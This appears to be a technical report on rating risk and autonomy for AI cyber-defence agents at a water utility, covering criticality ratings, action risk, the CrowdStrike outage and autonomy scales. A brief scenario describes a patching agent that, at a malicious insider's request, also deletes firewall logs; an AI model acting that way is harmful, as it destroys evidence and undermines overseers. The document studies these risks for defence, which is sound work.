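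The levels therefore describe the attacker that a zone must withstand. The operator considers consequences earlier, when it chooses a target level, because it will normally want stronger protection where an intrusion would do more harm. But nobody can infer the harm from the level. The utility might set level 3 for the data server because it is exposed to the office network, and for the chlorine shutdown because its failure could kill someone. A defence agent given only the levels would have no reason to treat the two differently.

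IEC 62443-3-3, which sets requirements for control systems, has a rule that is more directly relevant to agents. Security measures must not adversely affect the essential functions of a high-availability system unless a risk assessment supports it. Essential functions are those that must keep working to protect health, safety, the environment or the availability of the controlled equipment. For example, a system must not lock accounts that staff need for essential functions, even temporarily. If the protection at a zone's boundary cuts off all traffic, the essential functions inside must continue.

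To apply this rule to a defence agent, the operator has to identify the essential functions before an attack. At the utility, these are disinfecting the water, keeping the network under pressure and stopping a chlorine leak. In its 2023 guide, NIST similarly asks organisations to check whether security controls impair the safety system. NIST began revising the guide in January 2026, and its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes new or expanded guidance on AI in OT.

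### Grading harm with FIPS 199

To rate their systems, many operators borrow from NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199. US federal agencies must use it, and NIST invites private owners of critical infrastructure to consider it. It separates three kinds of failure. Confidentiality fails when someone reads information they should not see, integrity fails when someone alters or destroys information without permission, and availability fails when people who need the information or the system cannot use it.

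Each gets a grade according to the harm that would follow:

- **Low** means a limited effect. The organisation still performs its main functions, though noticeably less well.
- **Moderate** means a serious effect. The main functions continue but suffer significantly, or people come to significant harm short of death or life-threatening injury.
- **High** means a severe or catastrophic effect. The organisation cannot perform at least one of its main functions, or people die or suffer life-threatening injuries.

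The operator grades each type of information on a system for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The system's rating for each is the highest grade given to any of its information, which NIST calls the high-water mark. The example in NIST's standard, FIPS 199, is a power plant whose supervisory control system manages the distribution of electricity to a large military base. That system holds live sensor data and routine administrative records.

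| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Not applicable | High | High |
| Administrative records | Low | Low | Low |
| System, by the rule | Low | High | High |
| System, final | Moderate | High | High |

In the example, the plant's managers raise the confidentiality rating from low to moderate because a leak of technical details about the system could do more harm than a leak of the records. The rule sets a minimum rating, which the managers can raise at their discretion.

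Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, the highest of the three values is the system's overall level, so the power plant's system is high impact. The overall level determines the set of security controls the system must have, as *Selecting Security Control Baselines* explains.

The single overall level is convenient for choosing protection but discards information that matters for a defence agent. Clayton State University's *FIPS 199*, a short explanation of the scheme, includes a table in which two very different systems are both rated high overall. One is graded low for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and high for availability, and the other is graded high for confidentiality, low for integrity and moderate for availability. Disconnecting the first could be a disaster, while disconnecting the second might be justified to stop a leak. An operator should therefore keep all three grades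 in its records.

Another weakness of FIPS 199 in a plant is that it grades a system by the information on it. For simplicity, NIST assumed that this would also cover the harm from a failure of the system's processes, which is a poor assumption for equipment that doses chlorine. NIST corrected this in its later OT guide by telling operators to consider the physical process as well as the information.

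### Rating the five systems

The utility follows the OT guide and adds a column for how long it can do without each system.

| System | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Overall | Time before loss causes serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptops | Low | Low | Low | Low | Weeks |
| Billing | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Weeks |
| Data server | Low | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Days |
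| Pumping-control server | Moderate | High | High | High | About ten hours |
| Chlorine safety shutdown | Moderate | High | High | High | None |

An office laptop has an encrypted disk and stores few files. Losing one disrupts an employee's day, but even losing all of them would not interrupt the water supply. The low rating applies only to laptops that never connect to a controller, so the two in the van had to move to a higher rating.

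**Billing** holds names, addresses and bank details, so a leak would seriously harm customers. Someone who altered the records could send out thousands of wrong bills. Availability is rated low because bills can go out late, and the utility has checked that no pump or valve depends on the billing system.

The **data server** gives planners and water-quality staff copies of readings from the plant. False readings could lead them to a bad decision, so its integrity grade is moderate. Control room staff see the original readings on their own screens and can manage without the server for days. The server sits between the networks but does not need a high rating, because the firewall lets the control network send data to it and blocks any connection in the other direction. An intruder on the server would still have to get past the firewall to reach the control network. If an engineer had opened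 a firewall exception for a vendor, the integrity grade would rise to high.

An intruder on the **pumping-control server** could burst mains by raising the pressure, or let the pressure fall until dirty water seeps into the pipes. Without the server, the reservoirs eventually empty and the utility can't perform its main function. The grades for misuse and loss are both high, although misuse could do harm in minutes and loss takes hours. Confidentiality is moderate for the same reason as at the power plant.

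If the **chlorine safety shutdown** fails during a leak, people nearby may breathe the gas. It can also close the chlorine supply without cause, and then the works can't disinfect the water and has to stop sending it out. The shutdown has the same three grades as the pumping-control server, but the utility can never safely do without it, even briefly, because a leak could start at any moment.

To decide what an agent may do, an operator needs to rate actions as well as systems, because cutting a server's network link and switching the server off can have very different effects.

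CISA's sample ratings for water are a useful check on the utility's. They also put emergency shutdown, chemical dosing and supervisory control systems in the top class. They don't list data servers like the utility's, but the electricity and oil and gas versions put the nearest equivalent in the middle. Operator workstations are at the bottom, alongside lighting. The utility rates its workstations higher because its control room has only two, and staff could not see what the plant was doing without them. CISA would probably not object. It drew up the samples in online sessions with about 14 organisations, left out the steps that need knowledge of a real site, and says the results are not authoritative. Its guide also excludes risks to human life, so an operator cannot rely on it alone to rate a system such as chlorine shutdown.

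The utility then names an owner for each rating: the IT manager for the laptops, the head of customer services for billing, the control engineer for the data server, the operations manager for the pumping-control server and the process safety manager for the shutdown. CISA treats the owner as a medium-priority detail, below a device's network address. It deserves higher priority when a defence agent is in use, because someone must be available at any hour to tell the agent whether a system can stop. NIST also has senior leaders review and approve the ratings, which makes it harder for one department to understate the importance of its own equipment.

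### Devices missing from the list

An operator cannot rate a system it has not listed, and surveys suggest that most operators have unlisted systems. Honeywell surveyed 603 security, risk and operations leaders in critical infrastructure in May and June 2026, and only 21 percent reported a complete inventory, according to Help Net Security's article on overlooked equipment. Palo Alto Networks surveyed more than 1,600 leaders and found that most could not see every asset on their OT networks. The most common reason was old equipment, which 52 percent named (Help Net Security, *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment*, 2026). In the SANS survey of practitioners, 13 percent claimed full visibility of IT and OT at every stage of an attack (Infosecurity Magazine, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, 2026).

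These figures measure different things. An operator can list a device without being able to watch an attacker move through it, so the SANS question sets a higher standard than Honeywell's. Honeywell and Palo Alto Networks also sell products that fill gaps in operators' knowledge of their systems. Still, three surveys with different sponsors and questions all found that complete knowledge is unusual, and leaders have little reason to make their own records sound worse than they are.

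Organisations with better inventories seem to recover faster. In Honeywell's survey, 42 percent of organisations with a comprehensive or substantial inventory were running again within six hours of their worst incident, compared with 25 percent of those with weaker inventories. The group with weaker inventories had only 91 members, and well-organised companies probably do many other things better.

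The utility has to decide what grade its agent should assume for a device that isn't on its list. Assuming a high grade protects a forgotten pump controller from a hasty disconnection, but it would also protect an unlisted device that an intruder had plugged in. The better remedy is to keep the list as complete as possible. CISA recommends updating the inventory whenever a device arrives or leaves, even during an emergency change. *CISA Releases Guidance for Securing OT Systems*, from WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, points members to later guidance on keeping the record of their systems current, partly by using manufacturers' lists of the software in their products.

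### Shared services

The utility's IT department has long rated its login server moderate, because office staff could work for a morning without it. Dependency tracing shows that control room staff use the same server to sign in to the pumping-control screens. Anyone who controls the server can give themselves an operator's rights over the pumps, so its integrity grade has to be high.

FIPS 199 states in a footnote that password files and encryption keys need protection to match the most critical information on the system they serve. By the same reasoning, a login server that serves many systems should take the highest grade among them.

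Attackers know the value of these servers. Among incidents reported to SANS in 2026, theft or misuse of identities shared between IT and OT tied with ransomware as the most common type, at 31 percent. In May 2025, intruders at a US utility took user details from a server that manages mobile devices and used the stolen credentials to move through the network. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) reports that responders could not tell whether the intruders had moved towards OT, because there were too few records from neighbouring networks.

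A shared login also complicates suspending a stolen office account, which is otherwise one of the easiest cases for automation. If the same account gives access to the pumping-control screens, suspending it may lock out the operator on duty, which the IEC rule on essential functions forbids. An account's rating therefore depends on everything it gives access to.

Inheritance can rate too many systems high. Nearly everything in a plant depends on electricity, the network and the login server, and if all of it is rated high, the grade no longer helps anyone choose between systems. The utility can avoid some of this by changing the design. For example, once the control network has its own login server, the office login server can go back to moderate. NIST suggests optionally ranking the systems that remain high by safety or by importance to the service.

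The defence agent is itself a shared service. If it can disconnect the pumping-control server, an intruder who takes over the agent can too, so the agent's integrity grade should match that of the most critical system it can affect. Few operators seem to have done this analysis for any kind of AI. In a survey sponsored by two security vendors, only 11.9 percent of respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity, according to Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026).

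### Ratings that change

The utility's stored water lasts ten hours at ordinary demand. In a heatwave, people use about twice as much, so it lasts about five. If a reservoir is empty for cleaning, the district it serves has no reserve. The pumping-control server is rated high in every case, but the operations manager has about half as long to correct a mistaken disconnection during a heatwave, and perhaps only minutes in a district without a reserve.

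Other systems can change grade. During a contamination scare, health officials may need water-quality readings through the data server every hour, which raises its availability grade from low to high. Sommerer and colleagues would rescore organisations for each disaster, but an operator can't rescore hundreds of machines while an intruder is moving through them, so it has to write down the likely changes beforehand.

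In each entry, the utility also records what would change the rating and who declares the change. For the pumping-control server, the duty engineer phones the stations to confirm the reservoir levels before entering a new figure for the remaining hours. Software could calculate that figure from the level readings, but they come through the control network, where an intruder could falsify them.

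## How defensive actions are rated by risk

A system's criticality rating doesn't show what a particular action would do to it. The water utility rates its pumping-control server high, yet an agent can read a copy of the server's logs without affecting the pumps. A small change to a minor machine, however, can stop a service. In March 2008 an engineer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia installed a software update on an office network computer that shared data with a control system. When the computer restarted, it reset the control system's data. The plant's safety systems treated the missing values as a drop in cooling water and shut the reactor down for 48 hours, according to a Washington Post report that June.

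### What makes an action risky

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies and published in May 2026, says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An action's risk depends mainly on its impact, the likelihood of error, how many systems it affects, how long it lasts and how easily it can be reversed.

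Impact is the harm a defensive action does if it is a mistake. Switching off the pumping-control server has a higher impact than blocking one outside address on it, because a shutdown stops everything the server does, not just one connection.

An error may be a false alert or a harmful response to a real attack. The utility left probability out of its criticality ratings, but it can measure how often its own alerts are wrong. Suppose the agent checks 20,000 harmless events and two malicious ones each month, catches 99 percent of the malicious events, and wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand. Even with this accuracy, it would raise about 20 false alerts and two real ones each month. If it disconnected a machine at every alert, most of the machines it disconnected would be healthy.

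According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC's November advice on tools like ARTEX includes planting decoys called honeytokens, such as fake passwords, where no legitimate user would go. These provide better evidence of an intrusion, because someone who uses a fake password is much more likely to be an intruder than someone who logs in at an odd hour.

An agent's bad responses to real attacks are harder to count. As Martin reports, Chismon points out that attackers get a clear signal of success, such as when their malware "calls home", while defensive work often has no clear success state. If the agent blocks an address and nothing further happens, it may have stopped an intruder, or there may have been no intruder to stop.

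An action's risk depends partly on how many systems it affects, because individually tolerable mistakes add up. Isolating one laptop on a false alert inconveniences one employee, but isolating 200 closes the office. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's May guidance warns that agents may chain actions in unanticipated ways and turn minor errors into major ones. When rating a proposed action, an operator should therefore also consider what the agent has already done.

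Duration is how long the action stays in force. The pumping stations can run for half an hour without the pumping-control server, so isolating the server does not interrupt pumping if the isolation ends automatically after 20 minutes. An isolation that stays in force until someone lifts it could last long enough for the reservoirs to empty.

Reversibility is how quickly and completely the operator can undo an action and its effects. Staff can remove a new firewall rule in moments, but they cannot recover deleted logs unless someone kept a copy. In one of the May guidance's scenarios, an organisation gives a patching agent permission to write anywhere on its computers. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The operator therefore has to rate every action the agent's permissions allow, including those unrelated to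 its intended job.

### The NCSC's framework

Chismon's framework uses five factors to estimate the risk of defensive actions. Martin lists them as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Donald McFarlane of the security company Xcape, in comments published by Global Security Mag, lists them as potency, scope, criticality, rollout confidence and recoverability. The two lists appear to describe the same five factors.

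One of Chismon's examples of a defensive mistake is a firewall rule that breaks a business function. The utility's agent could make this mistake if it suspected an attack from a cloud provider and blocked all traffic to and from that provider.

- Reach, or scope, is how much the rule touches. It might apply to one laptop or to every computer behind the firewall.
- Impact, or potency, is how strongly the rule acts on whatever it touches. Slowing the traffic is milder than stopping it.
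- Criticality is the importance of the systems and functions affected, so the operator's existing ratings are useful here. The rule matters more if the control room depends on the provider than if only the billing team does.
- Predictability, or rollout confidence, is how sure the operator can be of the result beforehand. Staff who have tried the rule on a few machines have better grounds for confidence than staff who have only read it.
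- Reversibility, or recoverability, is how easily the utility can return to normal if the rule proves to be a mistake.

Predictability covers unforeseen side effects as well as false alerts, because even a rule written in response to a real attack can have them. Neither list mentions how long an action lasts. An operator could count duration under impact, but recording it separately is more useful because a time limit is often the easiest way to make an action safer.

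An operator that scores these factors should be wary of averaging them. Suppose the utility scores each factor from 1 (safest) to 5 and considers switching off the chlorine safety shutdown for one minute. Only one system is affected, engineers know exactly what will happen, and they can switch it back on at once, so reach, predictability and reversibility each score 1. Impact and criticality each score 5. The average is 2.6, which sounds moderate, but a leak during that minute could kill someone. The utility therefore rates any action as high-risk if a mistake could seriously disrupt an essential function, whatever its other scores.

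The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, joint guidance from August 2026, sets a simpler test, that autonomous actions should be "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Switching off the chlorine shutdown for a minute is narrow and easy to reverse, so it would pass if a manager had carelessly preapproved it. The guidance covers such cases separately by calling for human approval of high-impact actions, but the operator still has to judge the impact.

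Prior approval helps if the person who gives it knows the plant and has time to think, but it doesn't make an action safer by itself. Krell told Global Security Mag that each class of pre-approved actions should also have a clear owner for the equipment and a tested rollback, meaning that staff have practised undoing the action.

### Six actions at the water utility

The utility rates six actions, first on its office laptops and then on the pumping-control server and the station controllers it supervises.

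| Action | Likely result of a mistake | Time to undo | Office laptops | Pumping control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising an analyst | Someone is misled | Nothing to undo | Low | Low |
| Blocking an outside address | One outside service is lost | Minutes | Low | Moderate |
| Isolating a machine | Everything that relies on it is cut off | Minutes, but longer for the water system | Low | High |
| Revoking a credential | A user or program is locked out | Minutes to hours | Low | High |
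| Installing a patch | The machine fails or behaves differently | Hours to days | Moderate | High |
| Changing controller logic | Pumps or valves operate wrongly | Depends on the damage | Not applicable | High |

Advice is low-risk on both because the agent changes nothing. A tired analyst may follow bad advice, but has a chance to question it. Gathering evidence requires more care. Reading logs that the utility has already copied elsewhere cannot disturb a controller, but scanning the control network might, because some industrial equipment malfunctions when it receives unexpected traffic. David Duggan's *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2005) describes a simple scan for connected devices during which a nine-foot robotic arm swung 180 degrees. Another scan froze a system in a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. The utility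 therefore does not rate active scans of the control network as low-risk.

Thales, a French technology company that monitors networks for customers, describes a tool that writes suspicious addresses to a text file. The customer's firewall reads the file and blocks all traffic from those addresses. A mistaken block can be undone by removing the address from the file. In the office, such a mistake might stop a supplier's website from loading. But alarms from the pumping-control server reach the duty engineer through an outside text-message service. If the agent blocked that service's address, the pumps would keep running but the engineer might not hear about the next fault, so the utility raises the rating to moderate.

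The rating for isolation varies more between systems than the rating for any other action. Security software can usually isolate a machine by cutting its network traffic while keeping a link to the security team, who can then release it remotely. An employee whose laptop is isolated loses part of a day's work. Planners can manage without the data server for days, so the utility rates its isolation as moderate risk. Isolating the pumping-control server soon stops the pumps, and crews cannot run every station by hand.

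The rating for isolating the chlorine safety shutdown depends on how the agent does it. The utility rates cutting the shutdown's link to the control room as moderate risk, because the equipment would still close the gas supply during a leak and a siren at the works would still warn staff. It rates switching the equipment off as high risk, because nothing else would close the supply.

Revoking a credential is rated low risk when it belongs to an office worker who can get a new password from the help desk. The rating becomes high if the same account also opens the pumping-control screens. An attacker could repeatedly fail to log in under the duty operator's name, which might prompt the agent to lock the operator out. The rating also depends on the type of credential. Staff can lift a suspension quickly, but after revoking a digital certificate they normally have to issue a new one and install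 it everywhere the old one was used.

Patches carry more risk because they change working software and often require a restart. Lydia Zhang of Ridge Security, a security vendor, told Global Security Mag that her company had shown how a testing tool and a coding agent could together cut critical vulnerabilities from ten to none in four runs. That is good evidence that agents can remove flaws, but it doesn't show whether the repaired software still does everything its users need. The utility rates patches as moderate risk even on laptops because it sends them to every laptop, though a failed patch on just one would only be a nuisance. For the pumping-control server, it wants engineers to try a patch on a spare machine first.

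A wrong change to controller logic, the program a station's controller runs, can affect machinery within a second, even though the network may look normal. The utility rates such changes as high risk even at its smallest station. Engineers can reload the old program if they have kept a copy, but by then a pump may have run dry and been damaged.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent customers a faulty Falcon update that crashed their Windows machines, many of which crashed again each time they restarted. The outage involved no attacker or AI agent. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Hospitals postponed operations, some emergency call centres lost systems, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

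The update contained new patterns for recognising malicious behaviour, not a new version of the program. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, found that the patterns relied on 21 inputs but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the software looked for the twenty-first, it read memory outside the permitted area. Because the software ran in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's checking program should have caught the mismatch, but it was also designed for 21 inputs.

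Customers could delay new versions of the Falcon program until others had tried them, but CrowdStrike sent detection patterns to everyone at once. According to its first review, the company had relied on the checking program and on the trouble-free record of earlier updates of the same kind. In the NCSC's terms, it had overestimated the update's predictability.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others could not run long enough to download the correction. Someone had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file, often after finding a recovery key for the encrypted disk. It took about ten days to bring 99 percent of the machines back online.

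CrowdStrike could have limited the damage most easily by sending the update to fewer machines at first. If it had sent the file to one machine in a hundred and waited two hours, the same mistake would have crashed about 85,000 computers. The company has since begun to release these updates in stages. An operator can require an AI agent to work in stages too when patching every laptop or blocking an address at every site.

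### When an undo comes too late

Staff can restore a network link in seconds, but by then a physical process may have moved on. They can reverse an action before it does harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to restore < time before harm begins.

Suppose the agent mistakenly isolates the pumping-control server. The control room takes 10 minutes to recognise the mistake, the duty engineer takes 20 to decide that reconnection is safe, and reconnecting takes another 5. The controllers stop the pumps after 30 minutes, so a 35-minute recovery is too slow to keep them running, but customers would not lose pressure for nearly ten more hours. Whether the isolation counts as reversible therefore depends on whether the operator is concerned with the pumps stopping or with customers losing pressure.

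The water system also takes time to recover. Suppose the isolation lasts two hours, so the pumps stop for an hour and a half. On an ordinary day, the full reservoirs lose 15 percent of their water. If the pumps can deliver 2.2 times ordinary demand, they replace the loss in 75 minutes. In a heatwave, with demand doubled, the reservoirs lose 30 percent, and the pumps have little spare capacity and need 15 hours to refill them. Four such isolations in quick succession would empty the reservoirs, even if staff reversed each one perfectly.

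Reconnecting the server does not reverse every effect of the shutdown. If pressure falls far enough for dirty water to enter the pipes, the utility has to flush them and warn customers to boil their water while it waits about a day for bacterial tests. Restarting the pumps can also cause damage, because pumps that start abruptly send a surge of pressure through the pipes and can burst a weak main.

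Other industries have less time before a power cut causes serious damage. In December 2016, a fault on the Australian grid cut power to the Portland aluminium smelter for several hours. Metal solidified in the smelter's pots, and the plant needed months to return to normal production. Although this was not a cyber incident, a defence agent that cut a smelter's power for that long could do the same damage.

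Undoing an action can do harm, even on computers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's August guidance lists restoring a system and rolling back data as examples of "destructive or irreversible changes" that need human approval. If the utility rolls its billing database back to Monday, it loses the payments recorded on Tuesday unless it has another copy. An operator should therefore rate the risk of undoing an action separately from the risk of the action itself.

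### Proving that a low-risk action is low-risk

According to Martin, Chismon acknowledged in September 2026 that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy. ITPro reports that part of the problem is how to prove "deterministically" that supposedly low-risk actions really are low-risk. Such a proof would show that an action cannot cause a given harm, not just that it rarely has.

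A good record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. CrowdStrike's updates had a good record before the one that caused a global outage. Suppose the utility's agent has blocked 300 addresses without disrupting anything. If one block in a hundred caused a disruption, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the utility can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. But at a rate just below 1 percent, an agent that blocks 1,000 addresses a month could still cause almost ten disruptions in that time. The calculation also assumes that future blocks will resemble past ones, and an attacker can deliberately make them different.

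Chismon gives two examples of what a proof might involve. In one, AI helps analyse traffic logs to show conclusively that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect. The organisation could then close the other routes without cutting anyone off. But logs show only the routes people used during the period they cover. A year of the utility's logs might omit the backup radio link to its eastern station because the main link never failed. AI could find some of the missing routes by comparing the logs with network settings and maintenance contracts, but showing that none remained would be much harder.

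In the other example, AI reverse-engineers a system's software to find every network call it could ever make. A firewall could then block everything else without affecting the software. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out any method that answers such questions correctly for every program, but an operator may not need an exact answer. A list that includes some calls the program never makes is still safe to use, as long as it includes all the calls the program does make.

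The approach should work best on old control equipment that runs a small, fixed program. It works less well on software that reads addresses from a settings file or downloads new code, because the list of possible calls may include almost any address. Staff would also have to repeat the analysis after each patch.

Such a list could show that blocking a certain address will never interrupt the pumping-control server, but not that isolating the server is safe, because isolation also cuts the connections the server needs.

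## Scales for describing an agent's autonomy

An autonomy level describes how much an agent may decide and do without a person. To be useful to an operator, it has to specify who detects a suspected attack, who decides how to respond, who carries out the response and who can stop it.

An agent might investigate alerts on a company's network by itself but need an analyst's approval to isolate a machine when it concludes that an intruder controls it. Once the analyst approves, the agent disconnects the machine, and the analyst can reconnect it later. Published scales rate this agent's autonomy differently because they cover different parts of the arrangement.

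An autonomy level is also different from a permission. An agent may have permission to isolate machines but still have to ask for approval each time. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a scheme for authorising agents, defines the two separately.

### Ten levels for undersea vehicles

The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, and sound carries little data, so a vehicle without a cable needs a computer to do some of the work alone. The table below applies the levels, in the wording that later became standard, to isolating a machine.

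| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the analyst decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the possible responses |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Isolates the machine if the analyst approves |
| 6 | Isolates the machine unless the analyst vetoes this within a set time |
| 7 | Isolates the machine, then always informs the analyst |
| 8 | Isolates the machine and informs the analyst only if asked |
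| 9 | Isolates the machine and decides whether to inform the analyst |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the analyst |

The example agent isolates machines at level 5. Moving it to level 6 reverses what happens when nobody answers. If the only analyst on duty is asleep, a level 5 agent leaves the intruder connected, while a level 6 agent isolates the machine, as a level 7 agent would. An operator that chooses level 6 for its veto therefore needs someone awake to use it.

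The levels from 7 upwards differ mainly in what the analyst learns, and they don't cover whether the analyst can reverse the isolation. The scale also barely covers the investigation that leads to a recommendation.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) helped to fill that last gap in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They proposed grading four functions separately, each from fully manual to fully automatic: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The next table compares the example agent with a simple playbook that isolates any laptop with known malware.

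| Function | Example agent | Simple playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High | Low |
| Analysing it | High | Low |
| Choosing an action | Middle, because a person approves | High, because no person is involved |
| Carrying it out | High | High |

On the ten-level scale, the playbook reaches level 7 if it notifies an analyst afterwards. The agent reaches only level 5, although it does far more of the work. Both gradings are reasonable, but the reason for the difference is clear only from the four separate grades.

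Parasuraman and his co-authors meant the model to help designers decide what to automate. They proposed judging each choice first by its effect on the people involved, such as their workload and awareness of what is happening, and then by the software's reliability and the consequences of a wrong outcome. The grade itself does not include those consequences.

### Levels borrowed from driving

Many newer scales follow J3016, the standard for automated driving from the engineering body SAE International. At Levels 0 to 2, a person drives with increasing help from the car. At Level 3, the car drives in certain conditions, but a person must take over when the car alerts them. A Level 4 car also drives only in certain conditions, but it can reach a safe stop without a person taking over. A Level 5 car can drive anywhere a human could.

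Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, adapts these six levels to security software. He is concerned that vendors call products autonomous when people still do important parts of the work, which may lead buyers to reduce oversight. He cites XBOW, a tool that searches for software flaws and topped a leaderboard on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. XBOW's maker advertised it as needing no human input, but the company's security team reviewed its findings before submitting them.

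| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | A person does everything without software, which is practically impossible |
| 1 | Manual | Tools carry out commands, and a person makes every decision |
| 2 | LLM-assisted | AI suggests a plan, and a person carries it out |
| 3 | Semi-automated | AI plans, scans for weaknesses and exploits them in defined situations, while people check results and handle mitigation |
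| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | AI also handles mitigation, with some human oversight |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does everything in all conditions |

Mayoral-Vilches adds that a system which requires a human click can reach Level 3 at most, and that any human veto rules out Level 5. The example agent therefore can't go above Level 3. It fits that level only partly, because the scale describes software that tests systems by attacking them. The agent plans and searches, but it doesn't need to exploit weaknesses, and its main job, mitigation, appears only at Level 4.

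The rule about clicks is useful to an operator because the grade then shows whether a human approves the agent's actions. The rule doesn't come from SAE's driving standard, whose levels depend on who drives and who takes over when something goes wrong, not on whether the driver approves individual manoeuvres. A driver who takes over from a Level 3 car has to steer immediately, whereas an analyst who receives a request can spend ten minutes reading the evidence, though the intruder can continue the attack during that time.

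Small changes in wording can move the agent to another level. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a training framework for security AI, also adapts the levels of driving automation. It puts work that needs human approval at Level 2 and the automated sorting of incidents at Level 3. On this scale, the agent investigates at Level 3 but isolates machines at Level 2, so a buyer who asks for a single level could receive either answer.

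Other scales for security work are simpler. In *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), Level 2, "AI Acts with Human Approval", describes the agent almost exactly. But Level 3, where software acts alone except in unusual cases, has the label "Human-in-the-Loop", which most people would expect on the level that requires approval. An operator should therefore write out what the analyst does and not rely on the label.

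### Levels in nuclear plants and self-healing systems

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which the US nuclear regulator published in 2023, contains a table of five "notional" levels.

- Level 0 means that the plant doesn't use AI.
- Level 1, insight, covers AI for optimisation, guidance or business processes that would not affect plant safety, security or control.
- Level 2, collaboration, covers recommendations that could affect them and that a person vets and carries out.
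- Level 3, operation, covers decisions and operations by the software under human oversight.
- Level 4, fully autonomous, covers operation without human intervention or oversight.

The example agent falls between Levels 2 and 3 if the machine it isolates could affect the plant. A person vets the recommendation, as at Level 2, but the agent carries it out. Carrying out isolations requires access that an intruder could misuse, which an agent that only advises does not need.

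The NRC's levels also combine autonomy with consequences. Software that automatically isolates office computers with no connection to plant safety, security or control might belong at Level 1, even if nobody approves its actions. This makes sense for a nuclear regulator, which has little reason to inspect how office computers are handled. But a hospital that borrowed the scale might take Level 1 to mean that a person always decides.

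A footnote distinguishes automation, which follows predefined rules, from autonomy, in which training on data determines when the system acts and what it does. By this definition, a reactor's safety system is automated but not autonomous, although it can shut down the plant without human approval. The table has not become a set of licensing requirements. Flanders's later *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* covers the agency's own use of AI and has no autonomy levels.

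Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen (2026) use three levels of autonomy in *Self-Healing by design*. They work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, on software that detects and repairs its own problems, for example by restarting from a clean copy. Each level has configuration requirements, which state what the software's settings must allow or prevent.

At the low level, the software mainly keeps logs and must not take actions that could interfere with operations. At the medium level, it may take some actions alone, such as limited configuration changes, but must inform a person and get approval for several other actions. At the high level, it can change its configuration or response rules without human intervention. Finner and her colleagues say the level should be proportional to the owner's appetite for risk and perhaps to the system's current health. They allow owners to add levels in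 between.

The requirements make this scale more practical than a list of names, because an engineer can check whether the settings match the level. But the medium level is very broad. It includes both the example agent and one that isolates machines without approval but asks before changing a firewall, so the owner would still have to list which actions need approval.

### One agent on nine scales

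*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent by its user's role, from operator at Level 1 through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at Level 5. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for use at the oil company ExxonMobil, with five levels of allowed autonomy.

The table shows where the agent falls on each scale, and where it would fall if the operator removed the approval step. Without that step, the agent would isolate machines itself and then inform an analyst, who could release them. The placements are approximate because several definitions overlap.

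| Scale | Range | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 1–10 | 5 | 7 |
| Mayoral-Vilches | 0–5 | 3 at most | 3 or 4 |
| *CAI Fluency* | 0–5 | 2 for isolation, 3 for investigation | 3 |
| *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* | 0–4 | 2 | 3 |
| NRC | 0–4 | Between 2 and 3 | 3 |
| Finner and colleagues | Low, medium, high | Medium | Medium |
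| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | A0–A4 | A2 | A3 |
| Feng and colleagues | 1–5 | 4 | 5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | A1–A5 | A3 | A3 |

Most of the scales put the agent near the middle. Feng and colleagues' scale puts it near the top because the user is involved only to approve an important step. But a Level 1 agent on their scale also waits for the user's approval before carrying out an action it has suggested. Someone who looked only at the isolation step could therefore choose Level 1, while someone who looked at the whole job would choose Level 4.

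Removing the approval step probably matters more to an operator than any other change, but it doesn't change the agent's level on two of the scales. Finner and colleagues' medium level allows some actions with approval and some without. Zheng and colleagues' A3 requires human approval of actions, a way for people to reverse them, or some means for the agent to limit the damage. An agent that asks before isolating a laptop meets the first condition, and one that isolates it without asking but lets an analyst release it meets the second. A contract that specified only "medium" or "A3" would let a supplier switch from the first kind of agent to the second.

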